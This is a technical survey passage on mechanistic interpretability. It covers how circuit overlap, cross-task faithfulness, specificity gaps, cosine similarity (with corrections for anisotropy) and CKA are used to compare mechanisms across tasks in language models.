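Suppose two circuits have ten heads each and share eight. Their Jaccard index is 8/12 ≈ 0.67. On task A, the model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and A's own circuit 2.7, so F(A, A) = 2.5/2.8 ≈ 0.89. B's circuit lacks the two heads that copy A's answer into the output. The eight shared heads still collect the right information, but little of it reaches the logits, so B's circuit scores 0.5 and F(A, B) = 0.3/2.8 ≈ 0.11. The normalised score is 0.12, which means B's circuit recovers only about an eighth of what A's does, even though they share most of their heads.

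### IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour one of them is. GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They first used path patching to find the IOI circuit again in this larger model. GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name on IOI. On Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

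In both circuits, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, which in Colored Objects is the object named in the question. Mover heads, the equivalent of IOI's name movers, then copy an answer from the prompt into the output. The circuits differ mainly in how the repetition guides this copying. In IOI, S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects, what Merullo and colleagues call content gatherer heads direct them towards the right colour. Blocking these heads' attention from the end of the prompt to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the level of guessing among three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

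Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of path patching. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the Colored Objects circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

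The S-inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but they attended to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they suppressed the right answer along with the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the heads would help if they attended only to the wrong colours. To test this, they forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

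| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three S-inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new errors, but the accuracy gain alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because Merullo and colleagues supplied the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at two wrong answers should improve accuracy whether or not the tasks share a circuit.

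The changes in other heads are better evidence. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, all as expected from the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads can therefore control the mover heads on prompts about colours as well as names. But in GPT-2 Medium this connection worked well on Colored Objects only with the intervention, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the parts can work together on that task than that they normally do.

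Merullo and colleagues are cautious about the 78% overlap, saying that they don't have an exact way to measure it. There is no settled rule for deciding whether a component belongs in a circuit. For comparison, they found circuits for two more tasks. The greater-than circuit had 18 components, of which four (22%) were also in the Colored Objects circuit and three (17%) in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16, of which four (25%) were in both.

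These percentages are shares of one circuit's heads, whereas the 78% is a Jaccard index, the share of all heads in either circuit that appear in both. The counts above imply that the Colored Objects circuit has 28 heads, so its Jaccard index with the greater-than circuit would be 4/42, or about 0.10. The contrast with 0.78 is therefore larger than the published percentages suggest. But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy like the one in IOI, so 0.78 is weak evidence of how much two arbitrary tasks share.

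The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the logits in each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads had the same role in both tasks.

### How well overlap predicts transfer

Hanna and colleagues compared circuit overlap with cross-task faithfulness. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then ran each circuit on each of the other tasks and normalised the scores.

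Across all pairs, cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Despite these high correlations, Hanna and colleagues warn against using overlap to predict transfer. Circuits with almost nothing in common will fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits will succeed, so the useful test is whether overlap predicts transfer for pairs between these extremes.

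One pair of tasks consists of naming the country for a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") and naming the category of an item. Their circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Two variants of greater-than, one about price ranges and one about sequences of numbers, had a similar node overlap of 0.64, and their circuits transferred well in both directions. A node overlap of about 0.6 therefore did not show whether transfer would be good in both directions or only one. Edge overlap between the capital and category circuits was not notably high, so it did not indicate that the category circuit would work on capitals either.

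A symmetric measure cannot predict one-way transfer. Some of the asymmetry here probably comes from size, since the category circuit was much larger than the others and was also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and a test of gender bias. Hanna and colleagues also point out that the Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight, although some edges matter far more than others. The edge from the input to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial. They suggest weighting edges by importance, which would require researchers to publish the importance scores.

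Mondorf and colleagues found even sharper asymmetries in pairs of tasks in which one includes the other. They trained an encoder–decoder transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found a circuit of individual neurons for each. The "copy" operation reproduces the string, and "repeat" outputs it twice. The repeat circuit produced the exact answer on 90% of copy prompts, but the copy circuit produced it on 0% of repeat prompts.

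Their results also show that a circuit can score fairly well on faithfulness without getting any answer exactly right. They defined faithfulness as 1 minus a normalised divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's, averaged over output positions. The copy circuit got no answers exactly right on echo prompts but still scored 0.74, because the correct outputs for copy and echo are the same until the end of the string. At the position where the two outputs differ, it scored 0.47.

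The ablation may have contributed to these failures. Mondorf and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with averages from the circuit's original task, so a copy circuit tested on repeat prompts also received average activations from copy prompts, which could indicate the wrong operation. Kisako and colleagues' procedure avoids this because it takes every activation from the task being tested.

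Mondorf and colleagues report that they used set operations to combine circuits for related operations into new circuits that account for more complex behaviour. But a combined circuit that performs well may not correspond to one mechanism in the model, for the same reason that a circuit found on a mixed dataset may not.

### Parts that every task needs

Studies of overlap often treat a shared component as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that the component may instead be necessary for everything the model does. They make this criticism of Merullo and colleagues, Mondorf and colleagues, and Lan, Torr and Barez, who found in 2024 that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit.

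To distinguish the two cases, Li and Subramani tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which also estimates the effects of patching from gradients but changes how the gradients pass through the network. With each method, they found one set of circuits made of heads and MLP blocks and another made of individual MLP neurons.

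Each of 1,000 prompts had its own circuit, consisting of the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit contained every node that appeared in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 20 nodes and 17 of them are in the task circuit, reuse on that prompt is 85%.

The test of specificity removes a circuit instead of running it alone. Let D(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, when the circuit for task B is zero-ablated. Then:

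specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points. If ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point, and the addition circuit matters about as much to addition as the others do. If ablating the other circuits lowers it by only 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. The table gives Li and Subramani's results.

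| Nodes | Search method | Median reuse across prompts | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but neurons that recurred in at least half of the prompts' circuits made up only a small part of the circuit for any one prompt. When the threshold was raised to 85%, reuse was effectively zero. The neuron circuit for a task is therefore a small common core that excludes most of the neurons that matter on a given prompt.

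IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The ablation could still have reduced the logit difference a good deal.

Overlap between circuits explains the small gaps. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Neuron circuits had almost no overlap except between the two sets of science questions. Component circuits differed more between search methods than between tasks, since the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average index of only 0.23.

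Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern known as an attention sink. The other two attended to relevant words in every task.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable when the nodes are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, only 26 of which are MLP blocks, and over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits for the Gemma models were MLP blocks. Two sets of 20 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 14, so their Jaccard index is at least 14/26 ≈ 0.54 however they are chosen. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would also probably ruin its performance on any task. Both terms of the specificity gap would then be close to their maximum and the gap close to zero, even if the model used the blocks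 differently on each task.

Ablating a neuron circuit also removes much less of the model than ablating a component circuit. The reuse figures imply that the median neuron circuit contains less than 1% of the model's neurons, while the median component circuit contains at least 7% of the model's components. The larger gap for neurons may therefore partly reflect the smaller ablation.

Li and Subramani's other experiments address some of these concerns. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros barely changed the component results, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. They also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared components, using only components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to a task usually damaged other tasks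 at least as much as that task. For addition, however, it removed 95% of accuracy on addition itself and 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task had specific components.

In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across prompts, so using features did not resolve the trade-off.

The criticism applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues than to counts dominated by MLP blocks. Their overlap of 0.78 covers only attention heads. Their IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared far less with the circuits for greater-than and capitals, which is hard to explain if the common heads are necessary for every task. They also gave evidence that the shared heads did the same jobs in IOI and Colored Objects. Without such comparisons, high overlap is weak evidence for a shared algorithm.

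Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism. Models may learn operations that serve many purposes, and reusing them could help models generalise. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, probably depends on applying the same operations for retrieving and linking information in new contexts. On this view, it is a mistake to expect each task to have its own circuit, and the shared components are worth studying in themselves.

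Mover heads plausibly perform a reusable operation, since they copy names in one task and colours in the other. That claim is less convincing for MLP blocks, because two tasks can depend on different neurons within the same block. The near-zero overlap between neuron circuits suggests that this is common. To establish that a shared block performs a reusable operation, researchers would need to show that it computes the same thing on both tasks.

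A circuit can have a small specificity gap but low cross-task faithfulness, so a small gap is not evidence that the circuit transfers to another task. If two tasks need the same MLP block, ablating either circuit will damage both tasks. But each circuit may still fail when run alone on the other task, because it lacks some other part that the task requires.

### Linguistic and arithmetic circuits

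Kisako and colleagues used transfer to test whether models process language and arithmetic with separate circuits, as human brains largely seem to. They compared ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts per task, and used EAP-IG to select the top 2.5% of edges.

Their tasks vary the format of the prompt separately from the work it requires. In one task, the model must calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3. In another, the same problem is written in words. In a third, the expression is in symbols, but the model only has to spell it out, not calculate it. Two more tasks involve parsing. In expression parsing, the model must name the part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. In sentence parsing, it must find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence.

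The table gives normalised scores for six of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, calculated from Kisako and colleagues' unnormalised scores. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task they tested it on.

| Circuit from | Calculation, symbols | Calculation, words | Spelling out | Expression parsing | Sentence parsing | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation, symbols | 1 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
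| Calculation, words | 1.02 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Expression parsing | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1 |

The clearest result is that calculation circuits hardly depend on the format of the numbers. The symbol circuit recovered 93% of the word circuit's performance on expressions written in words, and the word circuit slightly outperformed the symbol circuit on expressions written in symbols. The two circuits also had relatively high edge overlap.

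Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The calculation circuits support this, since they recovered almost nothing on subject–verb agreement or sentence parsing. Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. In Qwen3-8B, the circuits for subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun's gender and naming an item's category scored between 0.38 and 0.48 on calculation in symbols. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored between 0.29 and 0.59. These scores are too high to call the circuits functionally separate without a control, such as scores for random sets of edges, which would help show how much of this transfer comes from components that any task needs.

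The linguistic circuits don't form a clear group either. In Qwen3-8B, the category circuit scored 0.48 on calculation but only 0.06 on subject–verb agreement and 0.08 on pronouns. Sentence parsing had more in common with spelling out expressions than with subject–verb agreement. The prompts for sentence parsing and spelling out are instructions about quoted material, while those for agreement are ordinary unfinished sentences. The form of the prompt may therefore explain some of the pattern that Kisako and colleagues attribute to the type of ability.

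The parsing tasks were meant to give language and arithmetic the best chance of sharing a circuit, because both require the model to work out how a sequence divides into parts. The circuits transferred poorly, scoring 0.32 and 0.20 on each other's tasks. The expression-parsing circuit also transferred poorly to calculation, scoring 0.40, the same as the subject–verb agreement circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on memorised results or a collection of heuristics, rather than calculating step by step after parsing the expression, as people do.

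Expression parsing is also hard to score. The main experiments measured only the first token of the answer, so in 6 + 2 * 5 the circuit only had to favour "2" over "6". When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, faithfulness on this task fell for most of the linguistic circuits. So some of these circuits' apparent success in the table probably comes from choosing the right first number without identifying the right part of the expression.

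Normalisation can hide failure on this task as well. In Gemma-2-2B, neither the category circuit nor the expression-parsing circuit recovered much of the model's performance on expression parsing, with scores of only 0.26 and 0.24 before normalisation. Yet the category circuit's normalised score was about 1.08, which looks like perfect transfer.

Transfer also depended on circuit size. With the top 5% of edges, the broad pattern in Qwen3-8B was similar. When Kisako and colleagues then used, for each task, the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85, transfer fell, especially from the two tasks that convert expressions between symbols and words, and the separation between language and arithmetic became clearer. They infer that the fixed-size circuits for those two tasks probably included edges that the conversion didn't need. The spelling-out circuit's score of 0.80 on calculation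 may therefore come partly from edges that spelling out doesn't need.

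## Cosine similarity between activations

Li and Subramani's results left open whether an MLP block shared by two tasks' circuits does the same work in both. One way to check is to compare its activations on the two tasks. A common measure for this is cosine similarity, which shows how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

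### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between one head's average output over many prompts on each of two tasks. It measures whether the head adds a similar vector to the residual stream on both, which is not quite the same as whether it performs the same operation. A mover head that copies "Mary" on one task and "blue" on another performs the same operation on both, but the vectors it adds may have low cosine similarity.

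Cosine similarity can also measure how far a patch restores the model's internal state. The researcher patches an early head in the corrupted run, then compares a later activation with its value in the clean run. The score means little without the same score from before the patch, because the corrupted activation may already be very close to the clean one.

The third comparison uses difference vectors. For each task, the researcher subtracts the activation on the corrupted prompt from the activation on the clean prompt and averages the differences over many pairs, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tasks' averages. The score shows whether changing the detail that the answer depends on moves the activation in the same direction on both tasks. The subtraction cancels whatever the matched prompts have in common. The pairs must be set up consistently, because if the clean prompts have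 singular subjects on one task and plural subjects on the other, the sign of the score will be reversed.

### Near-identical vectors with opposite effects

Suppose a head outputs (10, 1) on one task and (10, −1) on another, and only the second coordinate affects the logit difference. The dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each vector's squared length is 101, so the cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98. But the head raises the logit difference on the first task and lowers it on the second.

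The large first coordinate might represent something common to all the prompts, such as being in English. Subtracting this shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1.

Cosine similarity also ignores length. The vectors (10, 1) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, but at a fixed normalisation scale the second adds a tenth as much to the logit difference. Reporting the ratio of the two lengths alongside the cosine solves this problem.

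The score also depends on the scale of each coordinate, which may not match how strongly later components respond to it. If a later component's weights multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, the outputs in the example become (1, 10) and (1, −10), and their cosine similarity changes from 0.98 to −0.98. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which training determines the dot products between learned embeddings but not their scaling, so the cosine can be arbitrary. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that this result applies to embeddings trained with dot-product objectives, and that requiring every embedding to have length 1 removes the ambiguity. A trained transformer's activations are fixed, so their cosine isn't arbitrary in this sense, but it still weights coordinates differently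 from the components that use them.

### Why raw scores run high in language models

The example is exaggerated, but real activations have a similar structure. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and three other early transformers. Dimension i contributes its term in the formula, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity of two random tokens was 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions accounted for about 97% of it.

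Those dimensions also determined which tokens had similar activations. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and recomputed the similarities, the new scores explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. Yet zeroing the dominant dimensions in GPT-2's last layer barely changed the model's predictions. The values of these dimensions depended largely on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, so a high score could reflect little more than two tokens' similar positions.

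Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found even larger values in newer models, with a handful up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they stay roughly the same whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting these values to zero severely damages a model but replacing them with their averages does little harm, so the model depends on them even though they carry almost no information about the prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer of each model. Residual connections carry them forward from there, so they can affect comparisons at many later layers.

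*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A cosine similarity of 0.9 may therefore mean something quite different in each model.

Massive activations at the first token can't fully explain the high similarity. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over the words of a question, leaving out the surrounding instructions and formatting. Pairs of unrelated questions still had average similarities between 0.79 and 0.98 in ten recent models. Some of this similarity may be genuine, since all the texts were short factual questions in English. But in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026)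 used sentences in ten languages and found averages of 0.86 to 0.99 for random pairs in 21 models. Researchers call this tendency of activations to point in similar directions anisotropy.

A high average similarity can have two causes, which call for different remedies. A dimension with a large, constant value raises every score by a similar amount, but the other dimensions still determine which pairs score higher. A dimension whose value varies widely also affects the ranking, and can determine it. Holmström and colleagues' results suggest that both cases occur. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an average similarity of 0.99, but at the layer where each model's languages seemed to share most, OPT needed 3,477 directions to cover 98% of the variance, while Qwen needed only two.

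Those two directions can leave out important information. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a text's language from the activations. At the layers of Qwen3 models where a few directions dominated, classifiers that used only those directions did no better than chance, while classifiers that used only the remaining directions were 96–99% accurate. A cosine score determined by the dominant directions would therefore have missed almost all of the difference between the languages.

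All these studies measured the residual stream. The shared direction may be weaker or stronger in a single head's output, so researchers who compare heads need to measure it in the heads' outputs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives a check, which is to divide the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. A ratio near 1 means one shared direction dominates. For the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), the ratio is 10/10.05 ≈ 0.995.

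### Centring and standardising

The most obvious remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation over a reference set of prompts from both vectors. The average must cover more than the two vectors being compared, because subtracting the average of two vectors always leaves exact opposites, even when they have the same effect. For example, (10, 1) and (10, 3) both raise the logit difference, but subtracting their average, (10, 2), leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). If the average over a broad set of prompts is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, 3), and their cosine similarity is correctly 1.

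As with mean ablation, the choice of reference set determines what the comparison measures. Subtracting the average activation over English text removes what is common to English. Using IOI prompts as the reference set instead also removes what is common to IOI, including anything a head does the same way on every prompt.

Centring removes a coordinate's constant offset but not its large variations. Suppose two activations are (30, 1) and (30, −1) after centring, because the first coordinate varies a lot and happens to be high on both prompts. Their cosine similarity is 0.998. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the reference set. If the standard deviations are 30 and 1, the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine similarity falls to 0. A score of 0 is much better than 0.998, but it still doesn't show that the two activations have opposite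 effects on the answer.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections by comparing the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human judgements. Standardising was the most successful overall. Centring helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions varied a lot. Removing the top seven principal components usually helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

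Matching human judgements of word similarity is only indirect evidence that a correction is suitable for studying circuits. Standardising gives every dimension equal weight, including those the task doesn't use. Removing the top components can delete the signal a researcher is looking for if that signal varies a lot.

### Measuring along the direction that matters

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of each component's output with the direction that raises the logit difference. In the two-coordinate example, that direction is (0, 1), and the dot products are 1 and −1. They show the sign and size of each effect, which cosine similarity does not show.

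Projecting a component's output onto the logit-difference direction works directly only for components that write to the logits. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit acts mainly through the name mover heads, so the relevant direction is the one that changes those heads' attention. The direction can also differ between tasks. For IOI it separates "Mary" from "John", and for subject–verb agreement it might separate "has" from "have". In that case, projecting a head's output onto each task's direction can show that the head helps on both tasks, but not that it helps in the same way.

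The same approach improves the comparison between patched and clean activations. Suppose the clean activation is (10, 1), the corrupted one is (10, −1), and patching an earlier head moves it to (10, 0). The cosine similarity to the clean activation rises only from 0.980 to 0.995, although the patch has moved the activation halfway back. Measuring how far the activation moved along the line from corrupted to clean gives 0.5, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Zhang and Nanda use for outputs.

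*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how much a small change in an activation's direction can matter. The researchers patched activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model stores its confidence in an answer. At two neighbouring token positions in layer 25, the activation before patching already had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the clean one. Patching the first position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and patching the second recovered −1.4%. Vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.999 differ by about 4.5% of that length, and at the first position this small difference evidently carried much of the relevant information.

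### Comparing with unrelated prompts

A baseline shows whether a score is unusually high for the model. Park and colleagues measure the average similarity μ between unrelated prompts and rescale each score s:

corrected score = (s − μ) / (1 − μ)

After rescaling, a pair with the baseline similarity scores 0, and a pair with identical directions still scores 1. The baselines were 0.873 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.979 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a raw score of 0.98 becomes 0.84 in the Llama model but only 0.04 in the Qwen model.

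The correction becomes unstable when μ is close to 1. An error of 0.005 in the raw score would change the corrected score by 0.04 in the Llama model and by 0.24 in the Qwen model. Park and colleagues use uncorrected scores to plot results layer by layer, because the correction can exaggerate differences in the lower layers.

Correcting for a baseline also doesn't reveal opposite effects. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in the sign of their second component, yet they have a corrected score of 0.84 with the Llama baseline, because rescaling doesn't change which parts of the vectors the score reflects. A baseline is best used to rule out weak evidence, alongside centring or projection to find out what the vectors share.

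Patched activations need a different baseline, which is how similar clean activations are to one another. In the confidence experiment, 90% of the similarities between ordinary trials lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a score of 0.99 would have been unusually low. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared whole distributions of activations in this way. It found that three common intervention methods produced activations further from natural ones than natural ones were from one another, even when the interventions had the intended effect on behaviour.

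Difference vectors have a baseline closer to 0, since subtraction removes most of the shared part. The cosine similarity between two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. A cosine similarity of 0.2 between two tasks' difference vectors would be well above chance for random directions, though far from a match. Real difference vectors aren't spread evenly over all the dimensions, so the best baseline is the similarity between difference vectors from unrelated tasks.

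### Whether similar vectors have similar effects

Experiments with steering vectors test how well the direction of a difference between activations predicts its effect. A steering vector is usually the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and researchers add it to the model's activations to change its behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better, and failed on fewer prompts, when the individual differences used to compute the vector had a high average cosine similarity to one another. High similarity between the differences on one task is therefore useful evidence that a single direction represents the contrast.

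Cosine similarity predicts effects much less well between tasks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for different behaviours in four models and measured how each vector affected the other behaviours. Over 1,176 measurements, vectors with higher cosine similarity tended to have more positive effects on each other's behaviours, but the correlation was only 0.29. The correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect was only 0.04.

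Like circuit overlap, cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show whether transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, a vector from Spanish prompts changed a Qwen model's behaviour on Portuguese prompts by 87 percentage points, while the Portuguese vector changed its behaviour on Spanish prompts by 62 points.

High cosine similarity between two wordings of a task is also poor evidence that an intervention that works on one will work on the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) extracted function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations, from several prompt templates per task. In one Llama model, 4,616 pairs of templates had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.80, yet the vector from one template achieved less than 40% accuracy on the other. Across the models, the task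 a pair came from explained 40–58% of the variance in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

A low score isn't good evidence of different functions either. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 1) on true statements and (−1, −1) on false ones. Either coordinate alone separates them perfectly, but the two coordinate directions have a cosine similarity of 0. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found two directions that each distinguished real from fake items almost perfectly but had a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

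### Subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish

If cosine similarity can't establish that two tasks use a direction in the same way, researchers can take the direction from one task and intervene with it on the other. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) did this for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

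Activation patching was first used to find the important components in each language. In English, head 13.7 had the largest effect at the end of the prompt. Head 17.4 also helped, and head 17.7 worked against the right answer. All three had effects in the same direction in Spanish. The MLP block in layer 17 contributed more in Spanish, partly through neurons that promote verb forms in languages other than English, so the circuits were similar but not identical.

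Ferrando and Costa-jussà then examined how head 13.7 affects a neuron in the layer 13 MLP block. This neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Because the head acts through the neuron, the projection remedy here is to take the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They found that this dot product was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.

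They also ran principal component analysis on the head's outputs, separately for each language. In both languages, the first component clearly separated singular from plural subjects. One of the corrections to cosine similarity removes the top component, which would have deleted the signal for grammatical number from these outputs.

Finally, they added the English first component to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. This switched the model's preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the component had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. General damage to the model could hardly have produced these opposite effects, so the Spanish circuit does respond to the English direction.

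The test shows less about how strong the natural signal is, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the size of the intervention using a validation set. The results were also weaker in Gemma 2 2B, a later model in which head 19.3 plays a similar role. The intervention greatly reduced the Spanish logit difference in that model but fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that their findings may not extend to other model families or to more distant languages.

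In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. They patched every attention head, listed the effect sizes for each language, and correlated the lists. The lists were similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and much less similar between those languages and ones whose verbs don't change. English was in between, but it resembled the first group more closely in the third person singular, where its verbs do change.

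Gidi and colleagues found a stronger similarity when they measured how far each patch restored the logit difference between the two verb forms than when they measured the logit of the correct form alone. This suggests that the process of choosing between the forms is more similar across the languages than whatever else makes a particular verb likely.

Gidi and colleagues' main comparison ignores the sign of each effect, so a head with opposite effects in two languages counts as a match. It also compares where the important heads are, not the vectors they produce. They found that many of the shared heads attended to similar parts of the prompt in different languages, which supports a common function. But the evidence that one language's circuit can use another's number signal still comes from the intervention on English and Spanish.

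## Comparing whole sets of activations: CKA and related measures

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, so researchers who use it to compare two tasks usually average each task's activations first, which discards how a component's activation varies between prompts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses that variation. It takes two sets of activations for many inputs and measures whether inputs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other.

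Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing layers and networks. The matrix X holds one set of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. Y holds the other set for the same inputs, and may have a different number of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

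Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator can also be calculated from dot products between inputs. XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs in the first set, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results gives ‖YᵀX‖²_F. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If each set has only one feature, CKA is the square of their ordinary correlation.

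### What each measure ignores

CKA stays the same if one set of activations is rotated, reflected or multiplied by a constant. This makes it useful for comparing separately trained networks, which may represent the same information with differently ordered neurons. Three related measures stay the same under different transformations.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distances between all pairs of inputs in each set and correlates the two lists of distances, often by rank. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the directions in the two sets along which the inputs' values correlate most strongly. Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible.

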